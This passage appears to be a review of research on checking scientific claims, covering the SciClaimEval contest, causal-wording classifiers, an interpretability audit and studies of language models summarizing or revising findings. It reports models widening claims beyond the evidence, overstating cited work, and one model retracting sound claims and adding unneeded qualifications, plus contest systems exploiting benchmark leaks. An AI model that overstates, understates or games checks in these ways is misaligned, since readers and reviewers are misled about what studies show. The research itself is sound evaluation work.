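Before reading any trend, SciLens records which visual element stands for each thing named in the claim. With Qwen3-VL-30B, this procedure raised pair accuracy on figures from 38.8% to 54.3%, a much larger gain than on tables. Pair accuracy rose from 35% to 70% on flipped graphs, although there were only 20 such pairs, and by only about four percentage points on swapped category labels.

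Strong models are now only slightly less accurate when checking claims against figures. Bao and colleagues found that accuracy was lower on figures by 14.4 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-30B, 2.5 for GPT-5.5 and 1.8 for Claude Fable 5.

A careful reader can reject a claim that contradicts a chart without knowing that anyone edited the chart. For example, if an annotator swaps two names in a legend, the chart may show the lowest score for a method that the claim says scored highest. Bao and colleagues attribute most of their system's remaining errors to swaps that leave no visible trace, and argue that no model could detect them from the image alone. They are right about detecting the swap, but the task only requires checking the claim against the chart. Their own results support this distinction. When their system compared the two versions of a chart with swapped legends, it chose the right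 one in 88.9% of 63 pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

### How contest entries used the pairs

SciClaimEval became a contest at the NTCIR-19 evaluation campaign, and 14 teams submitted entries. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two best entries reached a pair accuracy of 98.1%. The six top-ranked entries all used the fact that claims come in pairs. The best entry that judged each item separately scored 73.8%.

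The SciTrue team, which tied for first, reports that it matched paired items by grouping identical sentences. The organizers had hidden the pair identifiers in the test data, but both items in a pair contain the same sentence. Grouping recovered all 352 pairs in the development set. The team's models scored each item from 0 to 1 on how well the evidence supported the claim. The system labelled the higher-scoring item in each pair "supported" and the other "refuted".

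If the original table scores 0.9 and the altered one 0.8, both would pass when judged separately. But if exactly one is known to be right, the system only has to rank them. For a combination of three models, this step raised pair accuracy on the development set from 72.2% to 93.5%, far more than switching models did. Without it, the combination gave both versions the same verdict in 96 pairs, "supported" in 65 and "refuted" in 31. This lean towards approval is a concern when the aim is to catch overclaims.

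The rules allowed the method, and Bao and colleagues describe it openly. They also found a worse leak in the development file, which always lists the supported item first. A system that breaks ties by position can therefore score well without reading the evidence. At one point, their software gave Claude Fable 5 a pair accuracy of 99.4% because the software used the hidden pair identifiers and filled in default answers for failed requests. The corrected score was 74.4%.

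The contest's other top team, from Bonn and Jülich, reported that its pair accuracy on the development set fell from 94.3% to 82.7% without the pairing. That is well above any single model in the table, but the team's entry included human review of selected cases. In their overview, Ho and colleagues call the pairing a shortcoming of their design and plan to remove it from future editions. A reviewer checking a real paper has no second version of the table to compare.

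### Do these test sets contain overclaims?

Few of the false examples in these datasets resemble overclaims.

| Dataset | Source of the refuted items | Closest thing to an overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | An expert negated true claims | None by design |
| SciFact-Open | SciFact's claims, with many more abstracts | Evidence narrower than the claim |
| SciTab | A language model reversed true claims | Wrong approximation words and half-truths |
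| SciClaimEval | Annotators altered tables and figures | Phrases such as "large margin", which the annotators set aside |

SciTab comes closest to testing whether models can spot inflated findings. Lu and colleagues examined 60 of its refuted claims and found that 41.7% gave the wrong result for a calculation, a third used the wrong approximation word, and 10% were only partly right. Some of its undecidable claims also go beyond what the table shows. But a language model wrote them as free-standing statements about a table, so they may not resemble the way authors inflate their own findings.

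*Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (2024) similarly reports that in most datasets the false claims are just negations of true ones. It names HealthVer, which collects real claims about COVID-19, as an exception. But those claims come from public discussion, so they test whether research supports what people say about the disease, not whether researchers overstate their own results.

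SciClaimEval uses researchers' own sentences but excludes the overclaims among them. Annotators could mark a claim "subjectively supported" if it relied on words they could not check, such as "competitive" or "large margin", or "unsupported" if the original evidence did not support it. The "unsupported" label would have identified real mismatches in published papers, but only claims marked "supported" went on to the next stage. Every refuted item in the dataset therefore pairs a claim that the original evidence supported with an altered table or figure.

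Ho and colleagues narrowed the test further by drawing their claims from paragraphs that refer to a particular table or figure. Titles almost never do this, and abstracts rarely do. A title such as "Memory makes language models reason" would not have entered the dataset, no matter how poorly its paper supported it.

Doctoring evidence can also create a detectable mismatch with the paper's text. Bao and colleagues built an additional checker that compares each image with passages from the paper. In one case, a table cell showed 80.52% while the text gave 85.52%, which exposed the edit. This kind of comparison can miss an overclaim, because the table and text can agree on every number.

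The scores do measure a useful skill, because a model that detects swapped names for A and B can find the right rows and compare them, which number tracing cannot do. For the invented team, that skill would be enough to check "A scored higher on average", but it would not show that the model can identify "A reasons better in general" as too broad. Unlike RIGOURATE, none of these datasets grades how far a claim exceeds its evidence. In their overview of the contest, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that support is rarely yes or no. They add that most of their mismatches are easy for people to spot and that nobody knows how common such mismatches are in real papers.

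### Instructions that let overclaims through

A system's instructions can also lead it to ignore overclaims. For SciTab, Saha and colleagues instruct MACE's reviewing agent that unverifiable side clauses "should not override a supported main claim". The same instructions define "support" as evidence that backs the claim in full. These rules conflict whenever a sentence combines a result with an explanation. If the agent follows the first rule, it accepts "A scored higher than B because its memory module helps it plan" based on the scores alone.

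Under MACE's instructions, agents judge phrases like "large margin" relative to the scale of the results, with no fixed cutoff. A fixed cutoff would make little sense, since a one-point gain can be large in one field and trivial in another. But the instructions do not mention variation between runs, so a gap that is mostly chance could pass as a large margin.

The test labels treat this leniency as correct. Saha and colleagues also tried a smaller model as the reviewing agent and examined its errors. One claim, from a set of financial reports, was that a company's international franchising revenue had risen by 40.6% because it had more stores, despite inflation and intense competition. The evidence confirmed the increase and mentioned inflation but did not discuss the competition. The agent answered "refute", which was marked as an error. Another claim was that models using one way of representing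 text "outperform" models using two others. The table showed ties with one of the two on several measures. The agent answered "refute", and this was also marked as an error.

"Refute" seems too strong in both cases, since most of each claim holds. But an editor can't tell from either "refute" or "support" which words lack evidence. Judging each part of the claim separately would show this, and SciLens already does most of this by separating the explanation from the result. It could list the explanation as unchecked instead of including it in a claim marked "supported".

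## How can causal wording be checked against a study's design?

The explanations that SciLens sets aside are mostly causal claims, which a table of results rarely settles. To check one, a reader has to look at the study's design to see what the researchers compared and whether they controlled the supposed cause or only observed it.

### One association, several wordings

Suppose researchers follow 1,000 people who drink wine and 1,000 who don't, and count 164 cancers in the first group and 56 in the second. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) gives sample wordings for a result like this: drinking wine "is associated with increased cancer rates", "might increase cancer risk", or "increases cancer risk". All three fit the counts, so a tool that only traced the numbers would pass them all.

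Now suppose that wine has no effect at all, but 80% of the drinkers smoke and only 20% of the others do. If cancer develops in 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers, the expected rates are

drinkers: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%

non-drinkers: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%

These are exactly the rates in the study. The drinkers' risk is nearly three times as high, and the gap is far too large to be chance, but the claim that wine "increases cancer risk" is false. Recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise, but the claim would still be false. If the researchers had decided by coin toss who drank wine, about half of each group would have smoked, and both groups would have had a rate of about 11%.

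According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a 2025 review, the medical journal JAMA allows causal language only for randomized controlled trials, and the New England Journal of Medicine does not allow it in observational studies. Some researchers think these rules are too strict, because careful analysis can sometimes justify a causal claim without random assignment. In the wine example, comparing smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers would make the difference vanish. This adjustment works only if the researchers recorded smoking and the groups don't differ in any other way that matters.

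The same review shows how a ban on causal words can fail. Of the 66 articles it covers, 59 used the term "risk factor", and some discussed risk factors as targets for intervention, which makes sense only if those factors are causes.

### Four levels of claim

A program can sort sentences by their causal wording. Yu, Li and Wang labelled 3,061 sentences from the conclusions of health abstracts with four levels of causal wording in *Detecting Causal Language Use in Science Findings* (2019).

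| Level | Typical wording | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct causal | "led to", "improved", "reduced" | "nutrition education for caregivers improved child dietary diversity" | 16.1% |
| Conditional causal | A causal verb with "may", "might" or "appear to" | A gene variant "might contribute to an increased risk of breast cancer" | 7.0% |
| Correlational | "associated with", "predictor" | Taller men "have an elevated risk of high-grade prostate cancer" | 32.6% |
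| None | No relationship between variables | "This approach may, however, be difficult to implement on a large scale" | 44.3% |

Two annotators agreed almost perfectly on a trial set of 30 abstracts (κ = 0.98), and one of them then labelled the rest. The team trained BioBERT, a small language model built for biomedical text, to assign the levels. It was right 90% of the time and did worst on the rare conditional causal sentences (F1 0.82).

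Yu and colleagues write that the model's most common confusion was between direct causal sentences and those with no relationship, but they count 82 such errors and 119 between correlational sentences and those with no relationship. Their statement holds only as a rate, since the model missed the relationship in 8.7% of direct causal sentences and 5.4% of correlational ones. When checking for overclaims, mistaking a correlation for a direct causal claim is the more worrying error, but the model did this with only 11 of 998 correlational sentences.

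Small trained models can beat much larger general ones at detecting causal claims. *PubMedCausal* (2026) tested models on detecting whether a biomedical paragraph contains any causal relationship. The best small model, trained on labelled examples, reached an F1 of 0.74, against 0.41 for Llama-3.3-70B, the best model given only a prompt. Llama-3.3-70B is an open model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about today's strongest models.

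### Causal conclusions in 81,132 observational studies

A classifier of wording can't determine whether a causal sentence is justified, since the sentence about nutrition education would be justified after a randomized trial. In *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, Wang and Yu (2025) therefore applied an updated version of the classifier only to studies that the PubMed database labels as observational, in which the investigators did not assign participants to treatments.

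They began with 160,256 papers and removed any that also carried a trial label. They then kept those with an English full text and a separate conclusion in the abstract, which left 104,508. Finally, they dropped papers whose conclusions made neither a causal nor a correlational claim. Of the remaining 81,132 conclusions, 31.0% contained a causal claim. Without the last exclusion, the share would be about 24%.

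The classifier labelled hedged causal claims as correlational, on the grounds that general readers often can't tell the two apart. A sentence with "can increase" therefore counted towards the 31.0%, but one with "may increase" did not. A conclusion was classed as causal if it contained at least one causal sentence. The 31.0% is close to an earlier figure from Cofield and colleagues, who read studies of obesity and nutrition by hand and judged that 31% used causal language inappropriately.

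Wang and Yu found causal wording in 31.0% of conclusions, but they did not assess the strength of each study's causal evidence. Some of those claims may rest on sound analysis, so the share that overclaim may be lower. Authors seem to take design into account, since causal wording was less common in cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at one time, than in studies that followed people over time.

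Causal wording also varies with factors other than study design. Wang and Yu's regression, which holds journal, topic and study type constant, implies that the odds of a causal conclusion were about 1.8 times as high for papers from Italy as for papers from the United States. Less experienced authors and smaller teams also used causal wording more often. Wang and Yu's own study is observational. In its abstract, they suggest that outside factors "may" influence causal wording, but they drop the hedge in the next sentence and refer to how such factors "help shape scientific conclusions".

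### Comparing two texts about one finding

Exaggeration detection compares a claim with another text instead of judging the study's design. If a paper reports that wine "is associated with" cancer and the press release says that it "increases" cancer risk, the press release exaggerates the paper, whether or not wine increases the risk. Wright (2022) argues in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* that science communication needs this comparison because true-or-false verdicts miss such subtle changes.

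Sumner and colleagues made the comparison by hand for 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles and 668 news stories. They rated the main claims on a seven-point scale, which is finer than the four levels and has separate steps for "linked to" and "can increase". Among press releases about correlational research, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the article did. When the press release exaggerated, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not.

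The study linking exaggeration in press releases to exaggeration in news is correlational, so it doesn't conclude that one causes the other. Something in a journal article could lead press officers and journalists to the same exaggeration separately. According to the paper, its figures probably understate the problem, because many journal articles already contain exaggerated claims.

Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, used these ratings to test language models. They added ratings from Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, a replication with press releases from 2014 and 2015. Each of the resulting 663 pairs consists of one sentence from an abstract and one from its press release. If s is the strength of a claim, from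 0 for a statement of no relationship to 3 for a direct causal claim, the label is

exaggerates, if s(press release) > s(abstract)

same, if s(press release) = s(abstract)

downplays, if s(press release) < s(abstract)

The press release exaggerated the paper's claim in 144 pairs, matched it in 406 and downplayed it in 113. Models did better when they rated each sentence separately and then compared the ratings (macro-F1 61.1) than when they judged the pair directly (47.4). Neither score is high, though the models were small by current standards. Rating separately also tolerates more error, because a model can misrate both sentences and still classify the pair correctly.

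The hardest pairs combined a direct causal claim with an indirect one, such as "increases cancer risk" and "might increase cancer risk". The two sentences can differ only in the hedge, so a model that rates both as 3 labels the pair "same" and misses the exaggeration. Pairs of two direct causal claims were also hard, and correlational pairs were the easiest.

The same comparison can be made between clinical guidelines and the studies they cite. Wang, Wei and Labrecque (2026), in *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies*, examined 300 statements from diabetes guidelines, of which 114 were causal. In 31 of those (27.2%), the causal wording was stronger than in any study the guideline cited. Some of this stronger wording may be legitimate, because several weak studies can together support a stronger claim, and comparing sentences one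 at a time can't show that.

These comparisons all use the source text as the standard. If an abstract already claims that wine increases cancer risk, a press release that repeats the claim counts as faithful. Finding an overclaim in the abstract requires comparing its wording with the study's method.

### Pearl's three rungs

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, made that comparison for papers on interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal activity produces its behaviour. They used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which sorts causal questions into three rungs. Their example is a language model that refuses some requests.

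| Rung | Question | Typical method | Wording at this rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Does this internal activity predict refusal? | Probing | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Intervention | Does changing the activity change how often the model refuses? | Ablation, activation patching | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| 3. Counterfactual | For this one prompt, which the model answered, would different activity have made it refuse? | Necessity tests | "encodes", "represents", "the circuit" |

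In probing, researchers train a simple classifier to read some property from the network's activity, without changing the network. In activation patching, they replace part of the activity with activity recorded on another input and observe how the output changes.

Pearl's notation separates the first two rungs. P(y | h) is the probability of outcome y among cases where h happens to hold, and P(y | do(h)) is its probability when someone sets h. For the wine drinkers,

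P(cancer | wine) = 16.4%, but P(cancer | do(wine)) = 11%

because assigning people to drink wine doesn't turn them into smokers. The third rung concerns a single case, such as whether a particular patient would have stayed healthy without wine. Even a randomized trial doesn't usually answer that, since nobody can observe the same patient both ways.

Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues therefore give each claim two rungs, one for the method and one for the wording, and subtract:

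gap = max(0, claim rung − method rung)

### A probing result worded as "encodes"

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on a network's sixth layer to tell whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The probe is right 85% of the time, and the researcher writes that the model "encodes" grammatical number in that layer. Probing is on rung 1 and the audit's codebook puts "encodes" on rung 3, so the gap is 3 − 1 = 2.

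Even 99% accuracy would not show that the network uses grammatical number to choose verb forms. The probe might be picking up something that goes along with plurals, such as word length, and even if the information is there, the network may not use it. The probe's accuracy would support the wording "Grammatical number is decodable from layer six." To claim more, the researcher could alter the activity the probe reads and see whether the model starts choosing the wrong verb form.

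Joshi and colleagues treat "encodes" differently elsewhere in the same paper. When they discuss a probing result worded this way, they say the missing evidence is an intervention, which implies a claim on rung 2 and a gap of 1. Their checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as an associational claim, which would mean no gap. The same sentence about the same probe could therefore have a gap of 2, 1 or 0.

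### The audit's results

The audit covered 186 claims from 50 papers. One claim was conceptual and could not be scored. Of the other 185, 86 had no gap between wording and method, 76 had a gap of one rung and 23 had a gap of two. So 99 claims (53.5%) used wording that can carry a stronger causal meaning than the method supports. The most typical case was an activation patching experiment described as finding "the circuit" for a behaviour, when other circuits might produce it too.

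The rate was 53.3% for claims in abstracts and 52.9% for claims elsewhere in the papers. Joshi and colleagues infer that strong wording is a habit of the whole field and not a result of condensing findings into an abstract. But only 51 claims came from outside the abstracts, which is too few to establish that. Even if the claims were independent, the data would fit a true difference of about 16 points in either direction. A check of 43 claims against the original papers also found errors in 16% of the entries, mostly wrong locations.

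Joshi and colleagues argue that the gaps come from a young field's loose shared vocabulary, not from bad results. Many interpretability researchers use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from", and several groups have replicated the findings of one paper whose wording claimed more than its methods supported. This is a fair reason not to treat the 53.5% as a failure rate. But the audit did not measure what authors meant, so it can't show that loose vocabulary explains the gaps. Even if it does, an outsider who takes "encodes" at face value can still be misled.

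The audit is designed to measure what such a reader might take away, so it ignores hedges and scores "may encode" the same as "encodes". The four-level scheme would instead move a hedged claim down one level.

### What the comparison depends on

All these checks depend on reading the study's design correctly. Wang and Yu could rely on PubMed's labels, but Yu and colleagues point out that other fields have no comparable data. In the audit, a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, determined the method's rung from each paper. The check of 43 claims found two cases where the model had overlooked an intervention and coded the work as purely observational, which creates a false gap between the claim and the method.

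Checking causal wording also requires agreement on what the words imply, which is harder to get. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, repeated the audit with the same codebook and worked examples. They all agreed on the method's rung for 69.9% of claims, but on the claim's rung for only 34.4%. The agreement coefficient for the claim's rung was 0.56, below the 0.6 threshold the team had set in advance.

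The headline figure depends on these judgments. Joshi and colleagues say the robust conclusion is that 47% to 54% of claims have a gap, depending on how one treats conventional phrases such as "the circuit". But the share of claims marked as having a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% across the seven models. Claude Opus 4.5 marked 41.9% with a fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% in the original session, where it had search tools and human oversight.

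Ordinary words can be just as ambiguous. In the title *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020), "following" could mean "after" or "because of". One remedy is to rate each phrase by how strongly it suggests a cause. Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022) did this for common phrases in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, after screening 1,170 articles from 18 prominent journals. The diabetes study used their ratings. Researchers can also use such ratings when they rewrite correlational findings as causal ones to test whether reviewers notice.

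Subtracting one rung from the other can miss a causal overclaim even when both rungs are right. The invented team built method A and tested it against method B, which is an intervention, so the study is on rung 2. "The gain comes from A's memory module" is also a rung 2 claim, so the gap is zero. But the team changed several things at once, so its comparison can't isolate the module's effect. Joshi and colleagues recognize that evidence on the right rung can still leave several explanations open, and they use a checklist to ask authors which alternatives they have not ruled out. The gap score doesn't account for these alternatives, so a checker would also have to record exactly what the researchers changed and compare that with the cause named in the sentence.

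## Do language models overstate or understate findings when they write them up?

A sentence can overstate a finding without any causal error if it covers more people or settings than the study did. Suppose that in a 12-week randomized trial of adults under 65, 60 of 100 patients improve on a drug and 40 of 100 improve on a placebo. "The drug helped these patients" describes the trial, but "The drug helps patients" also covers older people, longer treatment and patients who have yet to take it. A writer can add "60% against 40%" to either sentence, so a tool that traced the numbers would pass both.

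The second sentence is a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantifier such as "some" or "60% of". According to *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a hallmark of generics is that they tolerate exceptions. People accept "birds fly" even though penguins don't. This makes generics hard to refute. One patient who didn't improve would disprove "the drug helps all patients" but not "the drug helps patients", and the wording doesn't specify how many would have to improve for the second claim to be true.

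Researchers often widen their own claims this way. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in AI evaluation generalize from a particular model to AI as a class. It gives the invented example of a study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, then concludes in its abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". That conclusion would be too broad even if every score in the study were correct.

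### Ten models, 4,900 summaries

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether models broaden claims when they summarize. Of the ten models tested, four were older ones, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, and six were current in March 2025 but are well behind today's. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 summaries of 100 full-length medical articles.

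Two experts classed a text as "generalized" if its statements of results included a generic, a present-tense claim or a recommendation, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher classed 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from, and agreement was high (κ between 0.79 and 0.95).

One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Summarizing it, LLaMA 3.3 wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and it adds "safe", which the original conclusion did not mention.

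Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many more of the summaries had one, for the six models that received all three prompts.

| Model | Simple request | "Step by step" request | Accuracy request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
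| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

According to the paper's abstract, ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases, the range across their three rows. These figures are net of the conclusions that the models narrowed. With the simple request, for example, DeepSeek widened the conclusions of 29 abstracts and narrowed those of 3, which gives 26.

The accuracy request told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, and it backfired for most of them. It raised DeepSeek's figure from 26% to 67%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%. The paper's abstract introduces the 26–73% range with "even when explicitly prompted for accuracy", but the 26% comes from the simple request. With the accuracy request, the three models ranged from 60% to 73%. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but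 they did not test this, and they tried only one wording. Setting the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

They also conclude that newer models tended to do worse, but the pattern is uneven. With the simple request, the net figure rose from 31 for LLaMA 2 to 69 for LLaMA 3.3. In the GPT series, it rose from 30 for GPT-4 Turbo to 45 for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 21 for ChatGPT-4.5. No Claude model differed significantly from the original abstracts, but that doesn't mean their summaries matched the originals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 40 generalized summaries, compared with 20 among the originals (p = 0.064).

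### What "nearly five times" means

Peters and Chin-Yee compared models with people using 100 medical articles that experts had summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, whose readers are also experts. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote 600 summaries of the same articles. According to the abstract, the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain broad generalizations (the figure given is 4.85).

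That figure is an odds ratio. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so

odds ratio = [p_model / (1 − p_model)] / [p_human / (1 − p_human)]

An odds ratio of 4.85 means "nearly five times as likely" only when the event is rare. If 20% of the human summaries had generalized conclusions, their odds would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the models' odds would be 0.25 × 4.85 ≈ 1.21. That is a probability of 1.21/2.21, or about 55%, which is 2.7 times as likely. If half the human summaries had generalized, the models' share would be about 83%, or 1.7 times as likely. The difference between models and people is large and statistically clear (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70), but "nearly five times as likely" overstates it.

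The press widened the claim further. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings. But the comparison with people covered only 600 of the models' summaries and included neither Llama models nor Claude, which had stayed closest to the original abstracts.

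Like the press-release comparisons, the study uses the original text as its standard, so it cannot show how many of the broader sentences were wrong. The three features are also imperfect signs of scope. One abstract said its results supported using the Mediterranean diet to prevent further heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that doctors should consider it. Peters and Chin-Yee cite this as a description turning into a recommendation, although the original was already close to a recommendation. In the general science journals, 88 of the 100 abstracts already had generalized conclusions, so the measure could detect little further widening.

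### Tests of later models

Evidence on later models is mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 75 questions about papers on microbes and cancer, with no hallucinations or distortions. But GPT-5 left information out of 67 answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro out of 68. Many omissions are harmless, but leaving out a dose or a follow-up period can make a claim broader. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored clinical trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six aspects of faithfulness. Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average score of 1.55 on a scale where 1 is a clear violation and 3 is fully faithful. Factual accuracy had the second-lowest average, 2.29, because the summaries often gave numerical results imprecisely or incorrectly.

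*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) examines how the newest models describe other people's work. Zyskind took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a language-modeling conference, hid those papers from the models' searches, and asked the models whether anyone had already studied each question. When GPT-6-Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the questions unstudied. In ordinary answers, it plainly said that a question was unstudied only 8% of the time. It usually acknowledged that the question was open but said related work had already covered most of it.

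The models often overstated how fully a cited paper answered the question. They claimed 43 times that a paper answered it fully or in all but one core part, such as the method or the outcome. An independent check found that 34 of these claims overstated what the paper had done. When the models checked the same papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34, so they could often recognize their own overstatements. Across 22 models that received identical papers, the more capable ones judged the papers more accurately, but their answers differed more from their judgments (correlation +0.81).

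None of these studies repeats Peters and Chin-Yee's coding, so it is unclear whether current models still turn findings of limited scope into generic claims at close to the 2025 rates.

### How readers and models rate a generic

Generics matter more if readers interpret them broadly. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was, both on five-point scales. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 50 sets of answers each.

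Across all groups, people and models rated past-tense versions 0.36 points narrower than generics, and very slightly more credible. Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points narrower. A scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" may therefore intend a narrower claim than the public understands. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek instead rated generics broader than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points respectively.

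The participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 picked the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", in 52% of its answers, compared with 6% of people. Most people (64%) preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". DeepSeek chose that wording in 56% of its answers, so not all models prefer bare generics. Peters and colleagues caution that such answers reveal patterns in a model's output, not beliefs. They also did not test whether ChatGPT-5 uses the wording it picked when it writes up findings itself.

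### Abstracts and their missing hedges

Models may also be overconfident because the text they read is overconfident. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, gave full articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each article stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six journals, the discussion had the lowest average. In the other two, the humanities and social science journals, the three sections had similar averages.

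Thelwall plausibly infers that a model with access only to abstracts would be overconfident, but the study did not test this, because GPT-OSS 120B read every article in full. Access to the full text does not guarantee caution, though. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 6.7 times as high in models' summaries of whole articles as in the articles themselves.

Machine learning abstracts have become less hedged since ChatGPT was released in November 2022. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compares papers from four conferences before and after the release. Words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed level (9.29 and 9.25). The average abstract had 177 words in both periods, so hedges fell from about one in every three abstracts to one in every four.

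In their introduction, Jang and colleagues call this evidence that AI-assisted writing "produces more confident" prose. Later they say only that the data are consistent with AI removing cautious language. The later wording is the right one, because they did not measure which papers had used AI. They argue that a change in research norms should also have increased assertive language, but norms could change for hedges alone. The decline in hedging may also have begun before ChatGPT. Thelwall cites a study by Yao and colleagues of 2,652 articles in *Science*, in which hedging fell between 1997 and 2021.

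### When models retreat

Recent GPT models can also understate findings. Liao and colleagues use the term "defensive writing" for qualifications and retreats that the writer's material does not support. They asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers, all of which predate ChatGPT, so that each paragraph "holds up under peer review". Another model then counted the qualifications that had no basis in the original paragraph and tracked what had happened to each original claim.

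The authors' own paragraphs had 0.04 such qualifications per 100 words. GPT-4o's rewrites had 0.02, Claude Opus 5.5's had 0.05, GPT-5.5's had 0.29 and GPT-6-Astra's had 0.94. GPT-6-Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the authors' claims and retracted another 7.9%, writing that the claims did not hold or that the authors had not shown them. No other model retracted more than 1%.

A model that retracts a claim may be correcting it, so Liao and colleagues had two PhD students compare 58 claims with the full papers, without knowing which model had rewritten them. The claims came from GPT-6-Astra's rewrites under a stronger prompt, which told it to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The students first classified each original claim as "supported" if the results backed it as stated, "overstated" if they backed only a weaker version, "contradicted" if they refuted it, or an "interpretation" if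 it explained a result and the results neither confirmed nor refuted the explanation. They then judged whether the change was warranted. Both students found that GPT-6-Astra had changed 48 of the claims, and they agreed on the type of 39.

| Original claim | Changed | Both: warranted | Both: unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated or contradicted | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Interpretation | 15 | 6 | 4 |
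| Supported | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The model corrected real overclaims. In one case, it withdrew an explanation because the paper had never separated input length from other features of the data, and both students found the change warranted. But it also cast doubt on the finding that summaries from the journal *eLife* simplify more than others, even though the paper's readability scores confirm this.

Liao and colleagues conclude that GPT-6-Astra never retracted a claim that both students found supported, but they base this on only 18 changes that both students called retractions. The automatic tracker had counted 46. A language-model judge that saw only a sheet of each paper's results classed 30% of those 46 claims as supported. Liao and colleagues set the judge's labels aside because two other students rejected all 12 of the "overstated" labels they checked. But those students accepted 9 of 12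 "supported" labels, so GPT-6-Astra may retract sound claims more often than the 18 changes suggest.

The added qualifications were less useful than the retractions. The two annotators checked 60 of the qualifications, from three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. Four PhD students who read GPT-6-Astra's rewrites found the heavily qualified versions harder to read than those that were only polished, although AI reviewers scored the heavily qualified versions higher.

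### Does the model, the task or the prompt decide?

The prompt has the clearest effect, because Liao and colleagues changed it while keeping the model and the paragraphs the same. When they asked only for polishing, GPT-6-Astra added 0.03 unsupported qualifications per 100 words instead of 0.94. Prompts that didn't mention reviewers also led to unsupported qualifications. In a separate run with slightly different instructions, the rate was 0.77 when the prompt asked for text that would survive peer review, 0.61 when it asked for scientific accuracy, and 0.39 when it asked for each claim to be stated "as strongly as the evidence warrants".

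The results also vary by model. With the same simple request, Peters and Chin-Yee's net figure was 69 for LLaMA 3.3 and 11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the later study, three GPT models and Claude Opus 5.5 each reviewed a paragraph and then revised it to address their own criticisms. After one round, the GPT models had retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude.

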